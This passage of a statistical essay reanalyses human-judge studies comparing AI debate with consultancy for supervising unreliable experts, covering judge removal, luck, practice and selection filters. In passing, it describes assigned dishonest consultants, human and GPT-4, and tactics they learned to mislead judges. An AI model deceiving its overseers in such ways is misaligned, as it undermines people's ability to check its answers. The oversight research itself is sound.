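| One veteran | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| One other judge | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| One veteran and one other judge | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Two other judges | 5.8 | 10.8 |
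| Both veterans | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In case A, removing any single judge leaves a gain of between 4.3 and 5.7 points, but removing both veterans eliminates it. Removing judges one at a time therefore doesn't reveal that the gain depends on the veterans. When only one of them leaves, the other still judges a larger share of the debates than of the consultancies, and is still more accurate than the remaining judges.

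With eight judges there are 28 possible pairs, and only one of those pairs gives a gain of zero when removed. With 19 judges there are 171 pairs and 969 groups of three. A computer can check all of these in seconds, but the more groups an analyst tries, the more likely it is that one will make a large difference by chance. Larger groups also contain more of the data, so removing them tends to have larger effects.

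### The NYU result without its perfect pair

The two perfect judges supplied 36 of the 154 human debates, so their combined share is 23.4%. Pooled accuracy for debate was 84.4% and theirs was 100%. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.234 \times (84.4 - 100)}{1 - 0.234} \approx -4.8$$

percentage points. Without them, the other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 79.7%. This is a calculation from the counts recovered above, and it doesn't depend on how the 36 debates were divided between the two people.

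The effect on the protocol gain is harder to calculate, because the pair's consultancies must also be removed and the paper doesn't give their number. If the two had judged the same share of the consultancies as of the debates, they would have judged about 22. The next table shows the results if they judged 20 and if they judged none. The p-values come from the test of two proportions.

| Pair's consultancies | Others' accuracy in consultancy | Gain without the pair | p-value |
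|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 of 96 (74.0%) | 5.7 points | 0.32 |
| 12 of 20 correct | 59 of 76 (77.6%) | 2.0 points | 0.74 |
| 15 of 20 correct | 56 of 76 (73.7%) | 6.0 points | 0.33 |
| 18 of 20 correct | 53 of 76 (69.7%) | 9.9 points | 0.12 |

Debate stays ahead in every row, by between two points and almost the original 10.5. Removing the pair would lower both accuracies by similar amounts if they were nearly as good at consultancy as at debate, but would lower debate's accuracy and raise consultancy's if they were poor at consultancy. Michael has said that the two did comparatively worse in the study's other settings, where their samples were small. That rules out very little, because nobody can do better than 100%.

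Removing the pair would eliminate debate's advantage only if they had been right in just 10 or 11 of their 20 consultancies, which is no better than guessing. That seems unlikely for two people who helped to design the task and never misjudged a debate. If they had judged 30 consultancies, an accuracy of about 61% would be enough. The pair may well account for a substantial part of debate's advantage, but probably not all of it.

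None of the p-values is below 0.05, partly because fewer sessions are left. If the two judges had been exactly as accurate as everyone else, with the same 36 debates and 20 consultancies, removing them would leave the gain at 10.5 points, but p would still rise from 0.043 to about 0.07. Losing significance therefore doesn't show that these two judges created the result.

They also did not judge an extreme number of sessions. With 20 consultancies, their combined leverage would be 0.44, or 0.22 each if they shared the work equally. That is about twice the 19-judge average of 0.105, and MacKinnon and colleagues would probably not call it high. The pair affects debate accuracy because they both judged a fairly large share of the debates and had a perfect record.

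Their consultancy record would also depend on how many of their consultants were dishonest. Judges were right in 60% of the sessions in which a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. If those sessions were half of the consultancies, judges must have been right in about 88% of the rest to reach 74% overall. A judge who met more dishonest consultants than honest ones would therefore look worse without being any less skilled. The split could easily be uneven over a small number of sessions, so an analyst with the full records should check it before interpreting the effect of removing a judge.

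### Choosing whom to remove after seeing the results

The main objection to this exercise is that removing the best performers always lowers accuracy, since the change given by the formula is negative whenever $a$ is greater than $A$. Accuracy would fall even if all the judges were equally skilled and two of them were lucky. The fall from 84% to 80% is therefore not evidence against debate, and 80% is not a corrected estimate of debate's accuracy.

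The objection is weaker against a full leave-one-judge-out analysis, because the analyst removes each judge in turn rather than choosing one. It is also weaker when the question is about the protocol gain, because removing an outstanding judge might leave the gain unchanged or even increase it.

Removing the worst judges can also change the result. Suppose two judges in the NYU study had judged 16 debates and got only eight right. Removing them would raise debate accuracy by 4.0 points, to 88.4%. That is almost as large as the effect of the perfect pair, with fewer than half as many debates. Weak judges have more effect per debate because the pooled accuracy is already high. A perfect judge is only 15.6 points above it, whereas a judge who does no better than guessing is 34.4 points below.

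The judge with the most influence on the gain may not be one of those with a perfect debate record, so checking only the top of the debate leaderboard could miss them. There were only 96 human consultancies, so each one affects the gain more than a debate does. If a judge had an ordinary debate record of seven right out of eight but got only four of ten consultancies right, removing that judge would raise consultancy accuracy to 77.9% and cut the gain from 10.5 to 6.3 points. That is almost as large a change as removing both perfect judges would make if they had been right in 15 of their 20 consultancies.

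Deleting 36 of the 154 debates at random would typically move accuracy by about 1.6 points in either direction, compared with 4.8 points for removing the perfect pair. The comparison is unfair because the pair was picked for being the best of as many as 171 pairs, some of which are bound to look impressive by chance.

A fairer version would shuffle the right and wrong judgments among the judges, separately for each protocol, while keeping each judge's number of debates and consultancies the same. For every shuffle, the analyst would find the pair of judges whose removal lowers the gain most and record the drop. Several thousand shuffles would show how large that drop tends to be when the judges don't really differ. If the actual drop were well within the range of shuffled ones, the study would offer little reason to single out any judge.

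### What the full records could settle

Both the shuffling test and an exact leave-one-judge-out analysis require a record of who judged each session. Michael and colleagues must have had one, because their statistical model used the judges' identities. NYU's archive has offered the study's data for download since September 2024 as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023). If the dataset labels each judge consistently, the whole analysis would take a few minutes, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

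Khan and colleagues, who ran the other main study from this period, informally tested a GPT-4 judge on the NYU transcripts, according to a forum comment by their co-author Valentine. The judge was more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies, and it agreed with the human judges much more often on debates. The team left these results out of their paper, and the comment gives no figures.

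When GPT-4 judges every transcript, debate's lead cannot come from better judges deciding more of the debates, so a pure composition effect becomes a less likely explanation for the human result. But the original judges also influenced the transcripts by asking questions, requesting particular quotes and deciding when to stop, so a skilled judge could have left GPT-4 with better evidence. Removing the perfect pair's transcripts and retesting GPT-4 on the rest would show how much of its advantage on debates depended on their sessions.

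## Reading individual accuracy: skill, luck and practice

A chart of individual accuracy shows how often each judge was right in the sessions they judged, but not how often they would be right in new sessions or why some scored higher than others. The two judges with perfect scores in Michael and colleagues' study were probably lucky, but they may also have had a talent for the task, more practice, more patience, or an advantage from helping to design the experiment.

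### How much luck a perfect record can contain

Suppose a judge would get 84% of debates right in the long run. In a batch of 18 debates, this judge gets between 14 and 17 right about 80% of the time, so a score anywhere from 78% to 94% is unremarkable. If eight judges with this same accuracy each judged 18 debates and we ranked them by score, the top four would average about 90% and the bottom four about 78%. They would look like a strong group and a weak group even though all eight are equally good.

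A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit a judge's record. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but for a perfect record it puts the standard error at zero, which gives a useless interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval instead includes every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy. For a judge who got all *n* debates right, its lower end is

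$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}$$

For 18 out of 18, this gives 18/21.84, or about 82%. A judge with a perfect score over 18 debates could therefore still have a true accuracy slightly below the study's average of 84%.

The paper doesn't state how the two perfect judges divided their 36 debates, so 18 each is an assumption. If one had judged 30 and the other 6, the lower bounds of their intervals would be 89% and 61%.

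If eight judges each had a true accuracy of 84% and made 18 judgments, 144 in all, luck alone would produce at least two perfect scores about 4% of the time. Each judge would have a 4.3% chance of getting 18 out of 18, and at least one of the eight would do so about 30% of the time. For two particular judges named in advance, the chance that both would be perfect is only 0.2%. The chance is higher for the group because eight judges form 28 pairs, any of which could have attracted attention.

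So luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The study also found that every judge in the top half was right in at least 90% of their human debates, which would happen about 5% of the time if all eight judges were equally skilled. There were probably some real differences in skill.

If wrong or debatable official answers limit expected accuracy to 92.5%, two judges at that limit would get all 36 debates right only about 6% of the time. Either the pair who did so were lucky in their questions, or the true limit is higher.

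A judge's gain from debate over consultancy is even noisier, because it combines the luck in two scores. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study completed 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies on average. For a judge with that workload, the standard error of the gain is about 25 points, if we treat the sessions as independent and use the study's overall accuracies. Even if debate had helped every judge by exactly ten points, about a third of them would appear to do worse with debate. On a chart of these gains, debate would seem to help some judges much more than others, even though its true effect was the same for all of them.

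### Pulling extreme scores towards the average

Shrinkage corrects noisy individual scores by moving each one towards the group mean. Short records move furthest because they contain the least information about the judge. A simple version is

$$\text{estimate} = A + \frac{n}{n+k}\,(a - A)$$

where *A* is the group's accuracy, *a* is the judge's own accuracy and *n* is the number of sessions they judged. The constant *k* is the number of sessions at which the judge's own record counts for as much as the group mean. It is large when judges are similar in skill, since an extreme score is then more likely to be luck, and small when they differ a lot.

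We can estimate *k* for the NYU study from the statistical model that Michael and colleagues used as a robustness check. The model works in log-odds, and puts the variance in judges' general skill at 0.2. Around an accuracy of 84%, that is a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Dividing the variance of a single judgment (0.84 × 0.16) by the variance in skill (0.06²) gives a *k* of about 37. For a judge with 18 out of 18, the estimate is then

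$$84 + \frac{18}{18+37}\times(100-84) \approx 89\%$$

So the best guess is that this judge is about five points better than average, rather than 16. The table gives the same calculation for other records.

| Record | Raw accuracy | 95% Wilson interval | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 61–100% | 86% |
| 18 of 18 | 100% | 82–100% | 89% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 89–100% | 91% |
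| 15 of 18 | 83% | 61–94% | 84% |
| 9 of 18 | 50% | 29–71% | 73% |

These estimates depend on the variance, which is uncertain because it comes from at most 19 people. If the variance were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the estimate for 18 out of 18 would be about 93%. The estimates also assume that the judge is an ordinary member of the group. The two judges with perfect scores helped to run the study, so it might make more sense to shrink their scores towards the average for the researchers who judged, which could be higher but isn't reported in the paper.

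In the same model, judges appear to differ more in consultancy than in debate. In human debate, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 79% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 90%. The equivalent range is roughly 60% to 86% for human consultancy and 52% to 97% for consultancy with GPT-4. These ranges are calculated from the model's published variances and assume that a judge's general skill is unrelated to any extra skill in one setting. The paper gives no margins of error for the variances, but if the pattern is real, average accuracy depends more on who the judges are in consultancy than in debate.

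### Checking the best judges on new sessions

The top scorer among eight equally skilled judges, each with a true accuracy of 84%, will score about 95% on average in a batch of 18 debates. In the next batch, the same person will average 84%. Choosing judges for their high scores also selects for good luck, which doesn't carry over. Researchers who want to know whether a judge is exceptional should therefore choose the best judges from one batch and measure them on another.

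Picking judges for their perfect debate records also exaggerates how much more accurate they are in debate than in consultancy. Suppose every judge is right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, so debate raises everyone's accuracy by ten points. The judges with perfect debate records will average 74% in consultancy, and will appear to gain 26 points. The NYU pair reportedly did comparatively worse in the study's other settings, as we would expect even if debate helped them no more than anyone else.

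Psychologists have argued over the same problem in lie detection research. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported finding 29 "wizards" who were exceptionally good at spotting lies. Critics calculated that chance could explain that many high scorers, given how many people might have taken the tests. Bond (2008), in *Deception Detection Expertise*, looked for experts by assessing students and law enforcement staff twice, with four tests. Participants watched videotaped statements by paroled felons, and Bond identified two experts, both correctional officers.

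According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Charles Bond, a different researcher, and Bella DePaulo estimated how much people's scores would still differ on an infinitely long test, where luck would average out. They applied this method to 142 studies with 19,801 judges, and disputed O'Sullivan's view that people differ significantly in how well they detect lies. O'Sullivan maintained that the differences appear in suitably chosen groups. For example, some psychotherapists are quick to spot lies about feelings, while some police officers are better with lies about crimes. If skill is that specific, a second batch of debates about science fiction stories would show whether a judge is good at those debates, but not whether they would be good at judging anything else.

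Forecasting provides better evidence that top performers can remain top performers. The Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, called its best forecasters "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. But the project put its superforecasters into elite teams, which may have improved their forecasts. For a fair comparison, the best judges would have to work under the same conditions in both batches.

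A second batch of debates is more useful for showing that a judge was lucky than for confirming a small advantage. Researchers would need about 385 new debates from the same judge to have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 89% from one of 84% at the usual 5% significance level. The whole NYU study collected 241 debates, including those with GPT-4.

### Practice, talent, care and inside knowledge

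A judge who keeps scoring highly in new sessions is better at the task, not just lucky. The reason still matters, because an organisation can give its judges practice and persuade them to take more care, but it can't give them talent or the knowledge that comes from having designed the protocol.

The NYU judges had several kinds of practice. They also served as experts, so they could learn how to mislead a judge before judging someone who was trying to mislead them. They met the same small group of people repeatedly and could learn their habits. The software hid everyone's names until the end of a session, but the feedback form invited participants to guess who else had taken part. The group also developed its own norms. Judges usually decided against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers had not told them to penalise lies heavily.

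The researchers had a head start because they took part in an internal pilot before recruiting the university's debate team. They used piloting to choose the rules, including the 0.05-point penalty for each extra round. They calculated that a judge who is 90% confident should continue for another round even if it would raise their confidence by only two percentage points. A judge who knows this has a good reason to continue when others would stop, and stopping too early was a common cause of mistakes.

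Inside knowledge is unlikely to explain everything, though. The researchers told every participant how the questions were produced, and all judges learned the correct answer after each session. Only two of the six judges from the research team had perfect records.

Differences in care are easier to test than differences in talent. One of the judges with a perfect record has argued that more careful judging could raise debate accuracy to at least 90%, and that mistakes in consultancy would be harder to prevent. In a third of the misjudged debates, the judge stopped either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. If ordinary judges became as accurate as the best ones under that rule, patience would have accounted for most of the difference between them.

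### Do experienced judges see debates differently?

A 2014 experiment at an elite university debating tournament compared experienced and lay judges. Most of the 16 experienced judges had been chosen to judge elimination rounds at the world championships. The 40 lay judges were university staff and academically strong students who had never debated competitively and received about half an hour of instruction. Panels of three lay judges watched the 20 preliminary debates alongside the experienced panels, and each panel separately ranked the four teams.

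Four teams form six pairs, so two rankings can disagree on zero to six of them. Random rankings would disagree on an average of three. The lay and experienced panels disagreed on at most one pair in 44% of comparisons, on two in another 28%, and never on more than four.

The experienced judges often disagreed with each other. Before panels discussed the debate, total disagreement among their three members averaged 5.9 for experienced panels and 6.5 for lay panels, compared with about 9 for random rankings. The difference between experienced and lay panels was not statistically significant. Even so, the lay panels' rankings would have produced a different final, because two of the four finalists would have finished eighth and ninth.

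This makes it doubtful that years of competitive debating alone make someone a very different kind of judge. But the experiment measured agreement, and a competitive debate has no official correct answer. An experienced judge might agree with a lay judge about which side was more persuasive and still be better at noticing that it had left out a crucial quotation.

Practice at the actual task can also carry over from one study to another. The forum post *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots on programming questions. The five judges couldn't code, but they had worked on Khan and colleagues' debate experiments and needed little new instruction. They were right in eight of ten debates in each pilot, and in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second. The post attributes the high consultancy scores to AI models that argued badly for wrong answers,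 and ten judgments are too few to compare the protocols. These judges were novices at programming but not at judging, so a study that describes its judges as non-experts should also report how many debates and consultancies they have judged before.

### Debates in February, consultancies in June

The NYU study started with debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, so participants had much more practice at debate when they judged their first consultancies. The internal pilot included both protocols, so some of the researchers may have had a little consultancy practice before then.

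This timetable could have made debate look better or worse than it is. Suppose the protocol makes no difference, and a judge is right in 70% of their first ten sessions and 85% of later ones. They judge 20 debates in the spring, then ten more debates and ten consultancies in the summer, so they are right in 80% of debates overall. They would be right in 85% of consultancies if practice at debate also helps with consultancy, which would make debate look worse, but in only 70% if it doesn't, which would make debate look better.

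| What the judge learns from | Accuracy in 30 debates | Accuracy in 10 consultancies | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sessions under the same protocol | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| All sessions | 80% | 85% | −5 points |

If practice doesn't carry over between the two protocols, the judge is a beginner in every consultancy but in only a third of the debates. If it carries over completely, the judge is a beginner only in some of the debates. Practice probably carries over in part, because learning how question writers think should help under both protocols, while learning to interrogate a consultant may help only in consultancy.

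The experts were learning too. Debaters had months to get better at finding evidence, and Michael and colleagues think more skilled debaters make debate more accurate. More skilled consultants should make consultancy less accurate, because they deceive the judge better. In the feedback sessions, dishonest consultants learned that they could claim the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or win a suspicious judge's trust by appearing cooperative. If consultants were still beginners in June, they were probably easier to catch, which would have raised consultancy's accuracy and reduced debate's advantage.

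The GPT-4 sessions are a useful comparison because AI experts only joined the study in July, so the debates and consultancies with GPT-4 come from a similar period. Debate had no advantage in these sessions, which fits the idea that the timetable inflated its advantage in the human sessions, but fits equally well with the simpler explanation that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving people. The judges also still had more experience with debate than with consultancy.

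### How to identify a practice effect

To separate practice from the protocol, researchers need to record two numbers for every judgment: how many sessions the judge had already completed under the same protocol, and how many under the other one. They can then fit a model such as

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = u_j + \beta D + \gamma s + \delta o$$

where $u_j$ is judge *j*'s general skill and *D* is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy. The numbers of earlier sessions are *s* for the same protocol and *o* for the other. The coefficient β then compares debate with consultancy for a judge with the same amount of each kind of practice, γ measures learning within a protocol, and δ measures how much practice carries over. A fuller model would let people learn at different speeds under the two protocols.

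If everyone starts with debate, the data will contain no consultancies by judges who are new to debate, so those judges' performance can only be extrapolated from the model. The NYU records may offer a partial solution, because Michael and colleagues hired some participants over the summer, and anyone who started after June could have learned both protocols at the same time. Comparing only these participants' debates and consultancies would be fairer, but there may be too few to give a clear answer.

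Learning curves should follow individual judges. If weaker judges leave after ten sessions, average accuracy will then rise even if nobody has learned anything. But individual curves are very noisy. For a judge with 18 debates and a constant accuracy of 84%, the difference between the first nine and the last nine has a standard error of 17 points, so improving from seven correct to nine is weak evidence of learning. A model that estimates the average rate of learning and lets each judge's rate differ from it uses the data better than 19 separate curves.

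The best protection is for the software to pick debate or consultancy at random for each session, so that judges have, on average, the same experience when they start either one. Alternatively, half of the judges could begin with a block of consultancies and the other half with a block of debates, which would also show whether practice at one protocol helps with the other. But if future overseers will use only one protocol, it would be more realistic to train separate groups of judges on each and compare them after equal practice.

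Researchers should record the experts' session numbers as well. If judges learn to catch dishonest consultants at the same rate as the consultants learn to deceive them, the judges' learning curve will be flat, and without those numbers it will look as if nobody has learned anything.

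## Which judges are counted: selection and inclusion rules

A leave-one-judge-out analysis can show that two people account for most of a protocol's gain, but it reveals little about a study that selected and trained all of its judges before the test, because the judges who remain after each removal went through the same selection and training. In one such study, by Khan and colleagues, no two or three judges could have produced the result alone, but all 21 had passed a filter and practised for weeks.

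### From 30 recruits to 21 judges

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In a week of training, each recruit answered 24 fairly easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In a second week, each answered 24 hard questions about science fiction stories without seeing the correct answers afterward.

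In both weeks, the questions were split equally among four formats. Debate and consultancy each had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could question the experts between rounds. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions on the judge's behalf.

After the second week, the researchers removed the quarter of recruits whose answers agreed least with the others', and anyone whose written explanations they had rated "low". That left 21 of the 30 as judges. A quarter of the group is seven or eight people, so the agreement rule probably accounts for most of the nine removals.

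They chose not to filter by accuracy, because they wanted a method that would still work on questions nobody can answer with certainty. Agreement is a good substitute if the majority is usually right. Suppose a judge is right with probability *a*, the majority is right with probability *m*, and their mistakes are unrelated. With two possible answers, the judge agrees with the majority with probability

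$$am + (1-a)(1-m)$$

If the majority is right 90% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with it 82% of the time, and a judge with 70% accuracy agrees 66% of the time. But if the majority is right only half of the time, both judges agree with it 50% of the time, so filtering by agreement reveals nothing about their skill. Khan and colleagues checked accuracy afterwards and found that the recruits ranked in much the same order as they had by agreement.

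The 21 judges then completed a calibration exercise and spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments on prompts, word limits and debater models. These produced 2,362 judgments, an average of about 112 per judge. Including the training and filtering weeks, the average judge had made about 160 judgments before the main test. The 19 people in Michael and colleagues' study judged only about 22 sessions each, but they learned the answer after every one. Khan and colleagues stopped showing answers after the training week to limit further learning.

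By the start of the test, all 21 judges were experienced compared with anyone new to the task. It's hard to say how much the five weeks helped. Accuracy in static debate was between 86% and 92% in every experiment, including the first, but the questions and debaters kept changing, and the filtering had already taken place.

### The test and its result

The main test used 47 questions, each from a different story. Every judge received the same questions in a random order. The software assigned the formats using a Latin square, a layout that varied the format of each question between judges and spread the questions evenly over the formats. Over four weeks the judges made 953 of the 987 possible judgments.

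The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Debate's advantage was significant in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions.

The second p-value is much less secure than the first. If each format had about 238 judgments and the p-values came from a test of two proportions, they correspond to gains of roughly 11 or 12 points in the static version and 6 or 7 in the interactive one. Such a test treats the judgments as independent. Comparing the same ratios of gain to standard error with a t distribution for 21 judges would give p-values of about 0.004 and 0.06, if accounting for repeated judgments by the same judge left the standard errors unchanged.

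A composition effect probably doesn't explain the gain. Each judge made about as many judgments under one protocol as under the other, so the better judges can't have judged a much larger share of the debates than of the consultancies.

### Why two perfect judges could not carry it

The equal workloads also limit how much any one judge can affect the average. If 21 equally weighted judges average 88%, their accuracies sum to 18.48. Removing two judges who were always right leaves 16.48 for the other 19, an average of 86.7%. Debate accuracy falls by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.8 when the perfect NYU pair is removed, mainly because any two judges here supplied about 9.5% of the debates.

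Excluding the same two judges could reduce the protocol gain further if they were poor at consultancy. Suppose they were right in every debate but in only half of their consultancies, no better than guessing. Without them, consultancy accuracy would rise to 80.9% and the gain would fall from 10 points to 5.8. At least five such judges, almost a quarter of the pool, would be needed to account for the whole gain. These calculations use the rounded percentages and assume equal workloads.

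### How much the judges differed

Khan and colleagues also plotted each judge's accuracy. Accuracy varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. It varied most when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and about as much as in debate when the consultant argued for the correct one.

The causes of the mistakes suggest why. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, which even an excellent judge can't fix. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. A more skilled questioner might have succeeded, at least in the interactive version.

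Some of the extra spread is probably luck, though, because each judge had about 23 debates but only about 11 consultancies with a dishonest consultant. If every judge were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in debate, at 88% accuracy, and about 14 against dishonest consultants, at 65% accuracy. The plotted spread would have to exceed these figures to show that judges differ in skill.

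As in the NYU study, chance decided how many dishonest consultants each judge met, which makes it hard to compare individual judges' skill at judging consultancy. Suppose two judges are each right 91% of the time with an honest consultant and 65% of the time with a dishonest one. If one of them meets 14 dishonest consultants in 22 sessions and the other meets eight, their expected scores are 74.5% and 81.5%, although they are equally skilled.

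If every judge had met equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, a judge who had agreed with the first several would have had a reason to distrust the rest. Khan and colleagues instead let the numbers vary and corrected for the imbalance afterwards by averaging each judge's accuracy with honest consultants and accuracy with dishonest ones. A leave-one-judge-out analysis of their data should repeat this correction after each removal. Otherwise, removing a judge who met many dishonest consultants would raise consultancy accuracy by making honest consultants more common.

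Combining several judges' answers to the same question raised debate accuracy from 88% to as much as 98%. Each judge saw a newly generated transcript, so the gain may have come from the AI debaters' mistakes cancelling out rather than the judges' mistakes.

### The nine recruits who left

Removing judges from the test data can't show how well the nine excluded recruits would have done, because they contributed nothing to it. We can still calculate how badly debate would have to work for them to overturn the result. If all 30 recruits had taken the test with equal workloads, and the nine gained *g* points from debate, the overall gain would be

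$$\frac{21 \times 10 + 9g}{30}$$

If the nine judges gained nothing from debate, the overall gain over consultancy would be 7 points. It would reach zero only if debate made them about 23 points less accurate than consultancy, which seems very unlikely. Debate accuracy is more sensitive to the filter. If the nine had been right in 75% of debates, overall debate accuracy would have been 84% instead of 88%.

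The filter could have made debate's advantage look larger or smaller. Weaker judges may struggle to follow two opposing arguments and so gain less from debate, in which case removing them would make its advantage look larger. But if people differ most in their ability to handle dishonest consultants, a filter for agreement will mainly remove those who are bad at it. This would raise accuracy in consultancy more than in debate and shrink the gap.

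Data from the filtering week could help settle the question. All 30 recruits judged hard questions that week, so if everyone finished, the nine who were filtered out judged 108 debates and 108 consultancies. Analysts could calculate the protocol gain for all 30 and compare it with the gain for the 21 who remained, using the same questions. With accuracies of around 80% and 70%, the standard error of the nine recruits' gain would be about 6 points, so only a large difference from the others would be detectable.

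Because the same answers decided who was in which group, some of the accuracy gap in a direct comparison would come from bad luck rather than a lack of skill. It would be fairer to apply the agreement rule to half of each recruit's questions and measure accuracy on the other half. Even then, the results would cover only beginners, and the nine might have improved with the five weeks of practice they missed.

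Keeping every judge isn't automatically the right choice. Survey researchers face a similar problem with attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading carefully. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) reports simulations in which keeping all respondents understated the effect on the attentive ones. Keeping only those who passed three imperfect checks also gave a substantially biased estimate, though the bias shrank as the checks became more accurate.

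An organisation that used debate could apply Khan and colleagues' filter to its own staff, since the filter doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The 21 judges are the relevant group for an organisation that does this, but all 30 recruits are a better guide for one that has to use whoever is available.

Rahman and colleagues applied a quality filter to completed sessions instead of to judges. If one protocol produces more poor-quality sessions than the other, such a filter can change the accuracy gain even when it treats every judge alike.

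### Reusing five judges

A study can also inherit an earlier study's selection by reusing its participants. The two programming pilots in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* used five people from Khan and colleagues' experiments as judges. Each person judged two debates and two consultancies per pilot, which was a fifth of the data. With only ten debates per pilot, one mistaken judgment lowered debate accuracy by ten percentage points.

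In the first pilot, judges made two mistakes in debate and none in consultancy, so accuracy was 20 points lower in debate. Both mistakes were on the same question, and no judge saw a question twice, so two different judges made them. Removing either of those judges narrows the gap to 12.5 points, while removing any other judge widens it to 25.

In the second pilot, debate produced only one fewer correct judgment than consultancy. If one judge made both debate mistakes and another made the consultancy mistake, excluding the first judge would put debate 12.5 percentage points ahead.

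With only five judges, even a unanimous result would be weak evidence that one protocol is better. If each judge were equally likely to do better with either protocol, all five would do better with the same one 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

A commenter on the post asked how the researchers had selected the judges, and whether these judges resembled the people who might one day judge debates between superintelligent AIs. No reanalysis of the 40 judgments can show whether they did, because all five judges came from the same selected pool. The commenter also pointed out that the judges, who made little use of their search engine, could have asked both AIs what to search for. The post's author does not treat the pilots as evidence against debate, because the AI models argued so badly for wrong answers.

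### Building an inclusion grid

When a study has more data, analysts can test its inclusion rules by recalculating the protocol gain under every reasonable combination of them. The table lists five rules that matter in debate studies.

| Choice | Options | Possible reasons for a change in the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who also judged | Include or exclude | Inside knowledge, or unusual skill |
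| Judges removed by a filter | Include or exclude | The filter kept people who gain more, or less, from debate |
| Minimum judgments under each protocol | 1, 5 or 10 | People who judged only a few sessions differ from the rest |
| First sessions under each protocol | Keep all, drop 5 or drop 10 | Judges were still learning, or the busiest judges now count for more |
| Weights | Each judgment or each judge counts once | Busy judges differ from the rest |

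Together these give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 cells, each with its own gain, margin of error and number of judges. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, recommend including every analysis that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another.

By that standard, most studies need far fewer than 72 cells. The NYU study had no such filter, which halves the number. Its participants each judged an average of about eight human debates and five human consultancies, so dropping the first ten would delete most of the data. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges were hired workers with nearly equal workloads, so the researcher rule doesn't apply, a minimum number of judgments removes nobody and the weights hardly matter. Only the filter and the treatment of early sessions are left to vary, and testing the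 filter requires data from the filtering week.

The earlier invented study shows how the cells can differ. In case A, nobody gains from debate, but the two veterans judge more than half of the debates. In case B, the schedule is the same, but only the veterans gain from debate.

| Inclusion rule | Gain in case A | Gain in case B |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, each judgment counts once | 5.5 | 9.3 |
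| All judges, each judge counts once | 0 | 3.75 |
| Only judges with at least 15 debates | 0 | 15 |
| Without the two veterans | 0 | 0 |
| First ten sessions under each protocol dropped, each judgment counts once | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| First ten sessions under each protocol dropped, each judge counts once | 0 | 3.75 |

Dropping each judge's first ten sessions doubles the gain in case A, although none of the invented judges learn anything. The veterans go from 40 debates each to 30, while the others go from 12 to 2, so the veterans' share of the debates rises from 53% to 83%. An analyst who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that debate works better once people have practised. Counting each judge once removes the apparent improvement, but would make the result very noisy in real data.

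### What to fix in advance

Researchers should write down the grid of inclusion rules before they see how accurate anyone was, including the thresholds, the definition of a researcher and the order of the rules. If they drop each judge's first ten judgments and then require ten more, a judge needs 20 to qualify. If they apply the minimum first, a judge with ten judgments qualifies but has none left to analyse. For a study that has already finished, analysts can still set thresholds from the session counts and dates alone.

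Researchers should also name one cell of the grid as the main result, or readers won't know which figure would have been reported without the grid. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how people perceive congresswomen, is a useful model. It registered three exclusion rules in advance, chose one as primary and reported how many people each rule kept. The primary rule kept 3,601 of 3,845 respondents, and a stricter version kept seven fewer. Those two rules were bound to give almost the same answer, so their agreement is weak evidence of robustness.

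A registered exclusion rule still leaves researchers room for choice if it is vague. For the three experiments in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), researchers planned to exclude people who failed an attention check if those people "meaningfully skewed" the results. In two experiments, the results were essentially the same with or without them. In the third, excluding them changed whether three estimates counted as meaningful, though the differences were small, and the researchers kept everyone. They reported both versions, but with a numerical definition of "skewed" they would not have had to make this choice after seeing the results.

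*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers run sensitivity analyses and name the population their findings apply to. It also sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. Khan and colleagues' static result meets that threshold, but their interactive result and the NYU result for human experts do not.

### When the cells disagree

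The range from the lowest gain to the highest summarises a grid poorly, because adding one extreme rule can widen it. According to *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying multiverse analyses, scholars tend to think the purpose of such an analysis is to find out which choices matter. A specification curve helps by plotting the results from lowest to highest and marking the choices behind each one underneath. If all the high gains count each judgment once and all the low gains count each judge once, the difference comes from the weights.

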